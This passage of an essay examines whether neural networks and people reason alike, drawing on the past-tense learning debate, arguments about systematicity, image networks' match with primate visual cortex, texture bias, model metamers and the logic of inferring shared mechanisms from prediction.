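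Physicists have managed this at least once without such tools. Quanta Magazine reports that Rana Adhikari's team at the California Institute of Technology used software first created by Krenn to look for better designs for gravitational-wave detectors. The designs looked bizarre, and the team took months to see that one used an extra ring of circulating light to reduce noise, an idea theorists had described decades earlier. As with the networks that learned to multiply, the solution became clear once someone matched it with existing theory. Krenn worries about solutions for which no such theory exists.

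### A proof that anyone can check

Small chunks aren't enough on their own, as a recent mathematical proof shows. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It has about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. Each chunk is very small, but reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

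A version with 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both. The short version would take the same reader about 21 hours. At that length, mathematicians can study the proof and look for its main ideas as they would in a colleague's work, though a reader could still verify each step without understanding why the proof takes that route.

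The theorem's truth doesn't depend on the length of the proof or the opacity of Claude. The proof covers every case, and people can check it by program without knowing where the lines came from. The orbit network has no such proof, so people can only compare its predictions with the planets one at a time. The usual evidence for AlphaZero's best moves is more analysis by strong programs, because nobody can search chess to the end from most positions.

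The proof, however, is Claude's output, not the learned rule that produced it. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The Lean code doesn't record which ideas Claude tried and abandoned, or what in its weights led it to the ones that worked. A mathematician could understand all 76,000 lines and still be unable to predict how Claude would approach a different conjecture.

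## The past-tense network and the dispute over rules in the mind

The question of whether networks and people reason alike is older than deep learning, and researchers argued over it for decades using English verbs. Children learning English first use a few common past tenses correctly, including irregular ones such as "went" and "came". Later they start to say "goed" and "comed", and over several years they return to the correct forms. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko found that young children will often form the past tense of an invented verb, such as "ricked" from "rick". Many researchers concluded that children work out a rule, "add -ed", and at first apply it too widely.

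Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986) described a network that made similar errors without being given a rule.

### Verbs as overlapping triples of sounds

The network has 460 input neurons for the sound of a verb's basic form and 460 output neurons for the sound of its past tense. Each input connects directly to every output, with no hidden layer, for a total of 211,600 weights.

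A set of neurons that are on or off has no order, so the code has to include the order of a word's sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping triples, with # for the edge of the word. "Came" has three sounds (k, a long a, and m), so it becomes #ka, kam and am#. One neuron for every possible triple would have required about two billion weights. They therefore described each sound by a few features, such as "vowel" or "made at the front of the mouth", and assigned one neuron to each of 460 triples of features. The middle triple of "came" turns on 16 of these neurons directly. It also turns on many neurons for similar triples, so that what the network learns about one word carries over to similar words.

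This code partly replaces a hidden layer, which a network needs for problems such as exclusive-or. Each input already combines three facts about neighbouring sounds, so the network doesn't have to learn those combinations.

The researchers first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, for ten passes. They then added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 passes. When an output neuron was wrongly off, the training procedure raised the weights from its active inputs by 1, and when it was wrongly on, lowered them by 1.

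The network did well on the first ten verbs. After training expanded to the other verbs, forms such as "gived" and "gaved" together scored higher than "gave" for about 20 passes, and then the correct forms recovered. The network also matched some finer details of children's speech. For example, it tended to leave verbs ending in t or d unchanged, and errors like "gaved" became more common relative to errors like "gived" as training went on. These scores came from a choice among a few forms the researchers supplied, because letting the network produce any string of sounds throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time.

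A network with eight inputs and eight outputs shows why a correct form can disappear and return. Each input pattern turns on one neuron from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 with 8. Of the 18 possible patterns, one (1, 4, 7) is an exception and stays unchanged. A network trained on only the exception and one regular pattern learns both about equally well. If it then trains on all 18, the 17 regular patterns shift the weights towards swapping, and it begins to swap the exception too. Once the regular patterns cause few errors, most of the remaining corrections come from the exception. After 500 passes the network gets nearly everything right, using one set of weights for both the regular patterns and the exception.

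Rumelhart and McClelland then let the full network respond freely to 86 verbs it had never seen. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, only the correct form exceeded a set strength. For another 12, the correct form was one of several that did. Only wrong forms exceeded it for 6 verbs, and no form did for the remaining 6, including "jump". Some wrong forms, such as "membled" for "mail", were unlike anything a person would say. But the network also produced "wept" and "clung" alongside "weeped" and "clinged", so it had picked up some smaller patterns among irregular verbs. The children in Berko's study had not been perfect either, and gave the regular form of her invented verbs only 51% of the time.

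### What the training schedule contributed

Two years later, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism*, which traced the childlike errors to the order of the training examples. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first set and 80% of the second, and performance on irregular verbs fell exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland switched sets. They had defended this schedule by pointing out that children's vocabularies grow very quickly at some stage, and that less common verbs are mostly regular. But in records of three children's speech, regular verbs made up about half of the verbs at every stage, with no consistent increase before the errors began.

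Plurals are even harder to explain this way. Nearly all English nouns are regular, including the common ones, so children never go through a period when irregular plurals dominate. Yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings, starting more than a year before his first "foots". Pinker and Prince suggest that young children may not yet have connected "went" with "go", and so have no pairs from which to learn a pattern.

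They also showed that the input code fails to distinguish some words. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means straight and "albalbal" means ramrod straight. Both words contain exactly the triples #al, alb, lba, bal and al#, so the network can't tell them apart. It also can't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, because they sound the same. A set of rules that received only the sound would have the same problem, so this last failure isn't specific to networks.

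Their most useful argument about shared reasoning is a sketch of a rule-based learner that makes the same errors. It forms a narrow rule about changing the vowel from "speak" and "spoke", and a broad rule about adding an ending from regular verbs. Each rule gains a point of strength whenever a verb fits it, and a form's score is its rule's strength multiplied by how closely the rule matches the word. If the narrow rule has a match of 0.75 and a strength of 1, and the broad rule has a match of 0.2 and a strength of 2, "spoke" wins by 0.75 to 0.4. After two more regular verbs, the broad rule has a strength of 4, and "speaked" wins by 0.8 to 0.75. A child who says "speaked" after saying "spoke" could therefore be using either kind of mechanism.

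McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, set out predictions on which the two accounts differ. If Pinker is right that people have a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the ending should apply equally well to any verb, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule separately from the memory. Connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of simple units, predicts the opposite. Some evidence on the second prediction favours a rule. People are about as willing to add -ed to an odd invented verb such as "ploamph" as to an ordinary-sounding one such as "plip", whereas the 1986 network's responses depended strongly on how much a new verb resembled familiar ones.

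### Later networks on the same verbs

In a letter about their paper, Pinker and Prince stressed that their question was whether people learn the past tense the way a network does, and that they had never said networks couldn't learn it in principle. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear which side had won after 25 years of further work, although the network's main ideas had by then spread through the study of language.

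Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the task in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). Their network has hidden layers, reads a verb one sound at a time and writes the past tense the same way, so it needs no code of triples and can distinguish "albal" from "albalbal". They trained it on several thousand verbs, and it learned nearly all of them, including the irregular ones. It got about 99% of unseen regular verbs right but fewer than a third of unseen irregular ones, though a person who had never heard "go" would not guess "went" either. On invented verbs, its preferences correlated more strongly with people's than did those of an older program that learns rules.

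In *Are We There Yet?* (2019), Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater examined this last result. They trained the same network many times from different random starting weights and found that its correlation with people's answers varied considerably from run to run. When they treated each run as one participant and combined the results, the network matched people less well than the rule-learning program did. Modern networks have overcome the main engineering problems that Pinker and Prince identified, but the evidence that they inflect verbs as people do is weak.

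### Systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a more general objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind should explain why it has to be so.
3. If thoughts are structures built from symbols, as sentences are from words, the explanation is simple. Both thoughts use the same parts and the same way of combining them.
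4. A network can have a neuron for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John", so nothing about being a network guarantees systematicity.
5. A network could still be wired to build and process symbol structures, but then the symbols would explain systematicity and the network would only be the hardware.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network can represent structure without a separate neuron for each part. His method, the tensor product, represents a person and a role as lists of numbers. To pair them, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. It then adds together the results for all the person-role pairs. For example, John could be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and the role of lover could be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1).

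| | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| Lover combined with role | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Loved one combined with role | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Sum, held by four neurons | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 0, −2 |

No neuron stands for John, but the network can still recover who loves whom. Adding the first two numbers and then the last two gives (2, 2) for the first sentence, which is twice the vector for John, and (2, −2) for the second, which is twice the vector for Mary. The network uses the same four neurons and the same operations for both sentences.

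Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that such a network can be systematic but doesn't have to be. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has pointed out that symbol systems have the same weakness, since someone could write a grammar that allows "John loves Mary" and forbids "Mary loves John." This seems right, and it makes the argument a much weaker reason to prefer symbols. Both sides need a further assumption about how the system came to treat the two sentences alike. For a network, that assumption is about training, and researchers can test it.

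Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks on simple commands in 2018. The networks learned "jump" on its own and many phrases like "walk twice", but they almost always failed on "jump twice". In *Human-like Systematic Generalization Through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), they changed the training and compared the result with people. They showed 25 people examples of an invented language in which, for instance, "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three red circles. After learning a new colour word, participants had to work out what it meant with "fep". Their answers followed the language's rules 81% of the time.

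The network was a standard transformer trained on many small puzzles of this kind. The words changed meaning from puzzle to puzzle, so it couldn't memorise them and had to work them out from each puzzle's examples. It was right about 82% of the time. It also made some of the same kinds of errors as people, such as giving one circle for each word, or keeping the circles in the order of the words when the rule reversed them.

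The similar errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because Lake and Baroni deliberately included such errors in the training puzzles. The network also failed at kinds of generalisation it had not practised, such as producing sequences longer than any in training. The result does refute the claim that networks can't generalise systematically without built-in symbols. But Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the systematicity came from the training puzzles and not from the network's design. People's score is also a problem for Fodor and Pylyshyn, because someone who sometimes fails to apply a known word in a new phrase isn't perfectly systematic, unless these failures are only lapses of attention.

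### Following a rule and fitting one

Rumelhart and McClelland compare their network to a honeycomb. A simple rule describes the regular pattern of the cells, but the pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, and the rule is not written anywhere in the wax. A tiler who lays hexagonal tiles from a drawing might produce the same pattern, but the tiler is following a rule. A different drawing would lead to a different floor, and the tiler can check a tile against the drawing to see whether it is out of place.

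The past-tense network has a learned rule, as every trained network does. The dispute is over whether it also has an "add -ed" rule that it applies to verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland say it has no such rule and suggest that children may not have one either.

Failing to see a rule inside a system is poor evidence that it has none. Pinker and Prince note that the circuit diagram of a computer running a theorem-proving program shows no rules of logic. They distinguish networks that serve as the hardware for rules from networks that replace rules. If a network replaces them, a rule is only a rough summary of its behaviour. Unlike the tiler, the modular addition network doesn't follow a written formula, but the formula fits its intermediate steps and so describes more than the finished pattern. Researchers would need similar evidence from inside a past-tense network, or a child, to decide whether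 "add -ed" is one of its steps.

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that looking for rules in such systems is a mistake. He relies on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from how people use them in particular situations, which he called language games. A rule for using the word "cat" would need another rule for how to apply it, and that rule would need another, without end. Engineers train networks on examples because nobody could write down rules for such words. Demichelis concludes that asking for the rule behind a network's use of "cat" makes no sense, and that people can only give partial interpretations.

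The endless series of rules is a problem for someone who has to interpret a rule before acting on it. A network turns input into output by arithmetic, without interpreting its weights, and it makes sense to ask what procedure that arithmetic carries out. Training on examples doesn't rule out a clear answer, since the modular addition network also learned only from examples. Demichelis also sets a very high standard by reserving "explainability" for accounts with no ambiguity.

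The argument is more convincing for everyday words, which may have no short rule. However, one of Demichelis's own examples shows that a partial account can still be useful. An image network had learned to identify wolves by the snow around them, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Researchers could discover this without a complete definition of "wolf". People and networks both use words without stated rules, but Demichelis does not conclude from this that they work alike, since different systems can produce the same results.

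### Associations and symbols

Recent networks have revived a theory of mind that long predates connectionism. Associationism holds that people and animals learn by gradually forming and adjusting links between things they experience, as Ivan Pavlov's dogs came to link the sound of a bell with food. A standard formula for this kind of learning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, is

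ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where V is the strength of the link between a signal and the food, λ is the greatest strength the food can support, ΣV is how strongly all the signals present already predict it, and α and β set the pace. If the bell already predicts the food fully, a light that comes on with the bell gains almost nothing, because there is no error left to correct. The procedure that trained the past-tense network likewise changes weights only when the output is wrong.

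Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that deep learning supports a modest version of this theory. His claim is about what kind of learning takes place, not whether brains contain anything like a transformer. Language models predict the next word, image generators predict the noise added to a picture, and game-playing programs predict who will win. All three learn through many small corrections to their errors. Critics used to say that a single mechanism of this kind was too weak to explain human abilities, but Rothschild thinks that objection has nearly collapsed.

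He also cautions that these systems depend on designs that associationists never imagined and learn from far more data than any person encounters. Their success shows that such learning can produce impressive abilities, but it leaves open how much structure people are born with. Whether people learn in the same way is a separate empirical question. Rothschild adds that a network trained this way need not work by association. It could therefore learn verbs through thousands of small corrections and still end up with a step that adds -ed to any verb, even an unfamiliar one.

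An earlier paper by the same philosopher gives symbols a larger role. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language can reason well across many subjects, and that natural language makes this possible because it is compact. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. The video contains many details that don't matter, and a system has far fewer possibilities to consider when predicting the next word than when predicting the next image.

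Rothschild says that a system trained only on video would refute the claim if it could reason as broadly. But a language model may benefit more from the content of text than from its compactness, because much text records people's reasoning, including their arguments, plans and explanations. Researchers could try to separate the two effects by training one network on compact descriptions of events and another on the same amount of text that also explains them.

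Even if Rothschild is right, this role for symbols differs from the one Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. They argued that thoughts themselves consist of symbols, whereas a language model reads and writes symbols using a network whose internal workings may be quite different. A person who does long division on paper also depends on written symbols, but those symbols don't show what form the person's thoughts take.

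## Image networks and the visual cortex

The past-tense network resembled a brain only in being a set of simple connected units. Networks that recognise photographs resemble one more closely, because their layout comes from research on how animals see. They can also predict how neurons in a monkey's brain respond to pictures. If similar architecture ever justifies saying that networks and people work alike, it should do so for these networks.

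### From cats to convolutional networks

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in cats' primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Complex cells responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a small region. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) traces the design of modern image networks to Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that the cortex builds complex cells from simple ones.

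In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this idea into a network, the Neocognitron. Its layers alternated between "S-cells", which detected a pattern in one small patch of the image, and "C-cells", which activated if any of several neighbouring S-cells had detected that pattern. Later in the decade Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar layout with backpropagation. Researchers now call such networks convolutional, and InceptionV1, with its cat-and-car neuron, is one of them.

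A single row of pixels, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark, can show the two steps. Each detector subtracts a pixel's value from its right-hand neighbour's and outputs 0 if the result is negative, so it turns on only where dark changes to bright from left to right.

| Row of pixels | Five detectors | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

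The detectors behave like simple cells, since each one responds to the edge in its own place. Taking their highest activation, a step called pooling, gives something like a complex cell, which responds to the edge wherever it is. The next layer can detect combinations of edges, such as corners, and pool those in turn.

The cortex also processes images in a sequence of areas, and neurons in later areas respond to more complicated patterns and tolerate larger changes in position. But the network lacks several things that the cortex has, or does things that the cortex can't:

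- All the detectors in a layer share the same weights, here −1 and 1. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the brain cannot copy weights in this way.
- Signals in a standard convolutional network travel only forward. In the cortex they also circulate within areas and return to earlier ones, and Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, say that such loops play key roles in primate vision.
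- Cortical neurons respond a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and neighbouring neurons tend to have similar preferences. Standard networks have neither property.
- Many image networks learn from more than a million labelled photographs, while animals get very few labels.

### Predicting the responses of monkeys' neurons

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, compared networks with two areas of the macaque brain. The inferior temporal cortex, or IT, is the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and V4 supplies most of its input. The researchers implanted electrodes at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 and showed two monkeys 5,760 pictures of animals, chairs, faces and other objects on unrelated backgrounds, each for a tenth of a second.

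They also searched for a network that was good at sorting pictures into categories. The search used different objects and different backgrounds, and none of the recordings. The resulting network had four layers, with 1,250 neurons in the last one. To compare it with the brain, they used linear regression, which finds the weights w that best predict a site's response from the network's activations a:

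predicted response = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂₅₀a₁₂₅₀

The researchers fitted the weights separately for each site on some of the pictures and tested the predictions on others. The score is the share of a site's variation, excluding noise, that the prediction explains. Suppose 20% of a site's variation is noise, meaning that its response varies even when the monkey sees the same picture again. A prediction that explains 40% of the total variation then scores 50%, because only 80% of the variation is predictable.

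The median score was 48.5% for IT, almost twice that of the best earlier model. The network's second-to-last layer scored 51.7% for V4. Among thousands of simpler networks, those that classified pictures better also tended to predict IT better. When the researchers selected networks for classification alone, the best ones predicted IT as well as networks selected for predicting IT.

These results are impressive, but two systems can partly predict each other while using different steps, as versions A and B of the exclusive-or network show. B's first hidden neuron comes on only for the inputs 1, 0, while A's hidden neurons respond identically to 1, 0 and 0, 1. The best weighted sum of A's hidden neurons therefore predicts 0.5 in both cases and 0 in the other two, which explains a third of the variation in B's neuron. The same fraction holds for B's other hidden neuron, and for each of A's hidden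 neurons when B's are the predictors. All of this predictive accuracy comes from the shared function, since the correct outputs alone predict each neuron equally well.

As a control, Yamins and colleagues tested a hypothetical observer that knows the category of every picture and nothing else. It predicted responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and it explained almost none of the variation in V4 responses. Category knowledge alone therefore doesn't account for the match between network and brain.

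*STSBench* describes later work in which the order of the layers also matched the order of the brain areas. Early layers best predicted the primary visual cortex (V1), and later layers best predicted V4 and IT. This match depends on training as well as the network's layout. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, V1 and V4 matched the same layer of a network with random weights, and they matched different layers only after training on certain tasks. Accurate prediction does not require a hierarchy. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on scans of four human visual areas. A network with a separate branch for each area learned to predict them without arranging its representations in a hierarchy.

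### An elephant's skin on a cat

Most people who see a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant say that it is a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such pictures with a program that repaints one image in the style of another. They showed each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise to limit feedback in the brain, which the networks lacked. People then chose one of 16 categories. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture:

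shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Texture is often enough to classify ordinary photographs. A modified network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an animal's outline, had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50. Training rewards right answers, so it puts little pressure on a network to learn outlines when fur and skin are enough to identify the animal.

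Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Its architecture was the same as before, so the architecture can't have determined whether the network relied on shape or texture.

Newer networks have mostly kept the preference for texture. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) report in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that shape bias typically lies between 20% and 40%, whatever the network's design or the amount of data. They imitated the way human sight matures by starting training with blurred, low-contrast, faintly coloured pictures and gradually improving them. This raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 34% to 90%, close to that of adults and higher than that of any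 other model they tested, including much larger ones that also handle language. Most of the gain came from changing the contrast rather than the blur. The networks with the strongest shape bias lost some accuracy, but a network trained with a milder version of the method reached 70% and was slightly more accurate than the original.

A high shape bias does not guarantee that a network sees shapes as people do. Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape, which people spot easily. Their best network named the shape in 36% of the scenes. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs named it in only 14%, despite its high shape bias. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, since replaced by newer models, named it in 15% and 21%, even though the researchers had told them to look for a shape.

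Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the measure itself also has problems. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which categories the networks can choose from. When they could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures on average and the texture in 21%, a shape bias of 16%. When they could choose only from the test's own categories, the averages were 20% and 30%, a shape bias of 40%.

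Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, agreement among participants was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People's strong preference for shape may therefore be partly due to textures they couldn't identify. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did.

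The difference between people and networks is probably real but smaller than the gap between 96% and 22%. In Geirhos and colleagues' other tests, people were much better than networks at recognising silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. Those tests have a different weakness, since the networks had not been trained on such pictures.

### Pictures that only the network recognises

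A screen emits no yellow light, but its mixture of red and green light can look the same as yellow light. Two physically different stimuli are metamers for a system if it can't tell them apart. A system's metamers show which differences it ignores, and a network that recognised objects as people do should ignore roughly the same differences.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks as follows:

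1. Run the network on a photograph and record the activations in one layer.
2. Start a new image from random noise and record its activations in the same layer.
3. Work backwards through the network to find how each pixel should change to bring the two sets of activations closer. The weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat until the activations nearly match and the network puts both images in the same category.

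People then chose which of 16 categories each metamer belonged to. They did well with metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. They did hardly better than chance with metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten image networks in the main experiments and with two networks that recognise spoken words.

Training on repainted photographs didn't make the metamers easier to recognise, so the preference for texture does not explain the result. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer for images slightly altered to fool it, did make them easier to recognise. But metamers from the late layers of these networks were still harder to recognise than natural images.

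Other networks usually couldn't recognise a standard network's late metamers either. Similarly, each of the two exclusive-or networks has hidden neurons that distinguish inputs the other's hidden neurons don't.

People might also have private metamers, which would make the comparison unfair. Nobody can check this, because the method requires access to every connection in the system. Feather and colleagues answer that some changes to a network's training or design made its metamers much easier for people and other networks to recognise, so a system doesn't need private metamers to recognise things. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that human brains lack them.

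The first five networks included those that, at the time of the experiment, ranked first, second and fourth on a leading test of brain prediction. Across 26 networks, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between how well a network predicted the visual areas and how often people recognised its metamers. A network can therefore be among the best predictors of the brain and still respond the same way to images that look obviously different to people.

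### When accuracy and brain prediction part ways

In 2014 it seemed that better image networks would also be better models of the brain. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), by Linsley and colleagues, reported that this no longer held in three sets of data. Networks predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) better as their accuracy on ImageNet pictures rose to about 70%, when the best ones explained about half of the variation. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted IT less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

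Linsley and colleagues think highly accurate networks use cues that people don't. They asked people to mark the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that most influenced a network's answer. The match also improved with accuracy at first and then declined, as networks came to rely on backgrounds and even watermarks. When they trained networks to rely on the parts people had marked, the networks predicted activity in IT better. As with texture, what a network learns from seems to matter at least as much as its layout.

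### The dispute over prediction as evidence

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued more generally in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that predicting responses to a large set of pictures is a poor test of a theory, because the pictures don't isolate any one cause. Suppose a neuron in the brain responds to the shape of an elephant and a neuron in the network responds to the texture of its skin. Shape and texture occur together in ordinary photographs, so the network's neuron predicts the response of the brain's neuron. Only an experiment that separates shape from texture would reveal the difference. Bowers and colleagues wrote that image networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments in psychology.

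Tal Golan and colleagues replied in 2023 that deep networks "are not a single hypothesis" but a language for expressing many. On this view, the failures of ResNet-50 count only against ResNet-50, not against networks with other designs or training. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, defend the approach as a long-term programme that should be judged by whether it keeps producing new insights. Both replies seem fair, and the networks that learned to prefer shape support them. But they defend networks as a research tool, and a claim that a particular network works the way people do still needs evidence about that network.

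Gaurav Malhotra and Bowers argued in 2024 that networks predict activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) largely because they process the backgrounds of pictures. Feather, Khosla and colleagues replied in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) that IT itself carries information unrelated to an object's category, so a good model of IT should process backgrounds too.

Their main proposal is a stricter standard for success, under which a network passes if it differs from the animals' brains no more than those brains differ from one another, and if its behaviour meets a similar standard. By this measure, networks do better on IT than the earlier scores suggest. They predict it about 90% as accurately as one animal's brain predicts another's, so they have little room left to improve on the standard picture sets. This could explain why scores levelled off, though not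 why they fell. In a part of the monkeys' frontal cortex, networks remain far below the standard.

The test has a weakness when there are few animals. A network passes if a statistical comparison finds no significant difference and the network's typical distance is no larger. With two monkeys, as in the 2014 experiment, there are too few distances for any difference to reach the usual level of significance, so every network would meet the first condition.

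In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) limit how flexibly a network can be fitted to the brain. They look for the most restricted kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's neurons accurately from another's, and allow only that kind between network and brain. They also require prediction in both directions, because a huge network that contained everything in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), along with thousands of unrelated features, would predict IT very well, but IT could not predict the network. Their method distinguishes brain areas while still matching the same area across individuals, so a test can be strict and still allow accurate prediction.

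### Why different systems might match

Some researchers think that brains and networks match because all good systems converge on one best way to represent the world. The best-known version of this view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from 2024. Under this hypothesis, remaining differences are a sign that a system has not learned enough.

Bosch and colleagues reject this. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the part of the world that an animal can perceive and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red, so their vision differs from human vision without being defective. In their view, image networks resemble human brains because people took the training photographs, named the categories and designed the networks' layouts. They predict that systems with different senses and goals will resemble one another less, however much they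 learn.

To test this, researchers would have to train networks on data, bodies and goals much less like those of people. The differences among existing systems support Bosch and colleagues' hypothesis, because a preference for texture is too regular to be random error. But unless the hypothesis predicts which constraints matter most, it could explain almost any result after the fact, since any two systems share some constraints and differ in others.

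### The logical form of the argument

If people and networks resemble each other because they deal with similar pictures and tasks, then a match could arise without a shared mechanism. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that a common way of reasoning ignores this possibility:

1. If the network shares a mechanism with the brain, it will predict the brain's responses.
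2. It does predict them.
3. Therefore it shares a mechanism with the brain.

This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The same reasoning would prove that a clock with a microchip contains clockwork, because clockwork would also show the right time. Guest and Martin point out that when a network misclassifies an image that people find easy, researchers tend to conclude that the network needs some adjustment, not that it works differently from human vision.

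The argument from failure is the logically valid one. If a network discards the same details as people do, people should recognise its metamers. They don't recognise those from its later layers, so the network discards different details. It may still share some steps with the brain, particularly in the early layers, whose metamers people do recognise.

A successful prediction can still count as evidence, and probability theory gives a way to say how much. Let p be the belief in a shared mechanism before the test, m the chance of a match if there is one, and n the chance of a match if there isn't. The belief after a match is then

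pm / (pm + (1 − p)n)

The following numbers are only illustrations.

| Prior belief p | Match if shared, m | Match if not shared, n | Belief after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69 |

The brain-like network is equally likely to pass in both rows. The rows differ in how easily other networks pass, and the evidence suggests that many do. Bosch and colleagues note that networks with drastically different designs and training predict brain data about equally well. If two networks with different mechanisms both match the brain, at least one does so without sharing the brain's mechanism. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* likewise treats accurate prediction only as a check on its networks, because many networks can fit the same brain data. Yamins and colleagues' category-only observer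 shows that n is not close to 1, but the standard test still seems nearer to the first row than to the second. Stricter tests are useful because they lower n.

The same calculation applies to failures. Suppose people would recognise a network's metamers with probability 0.9 if the mechanism were shared and 0.3 if it were not. If they fail to recognise them, a 0.27 probability that the mechanism is shared falls to 0.05, and even a probability of 0.69 falls to 0.24.

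### What a similar architecture justifies

Architecture affects this calculation mainly through the prior. Someone who knows that a network's layout came from the visual cortex may reasonably start with a prior of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the match in the first row would then raise it to 0.5. A much higher prior would be hard to defend, because ResNet-50 can rely on either texture or shape depending on its training, even with the same layout.

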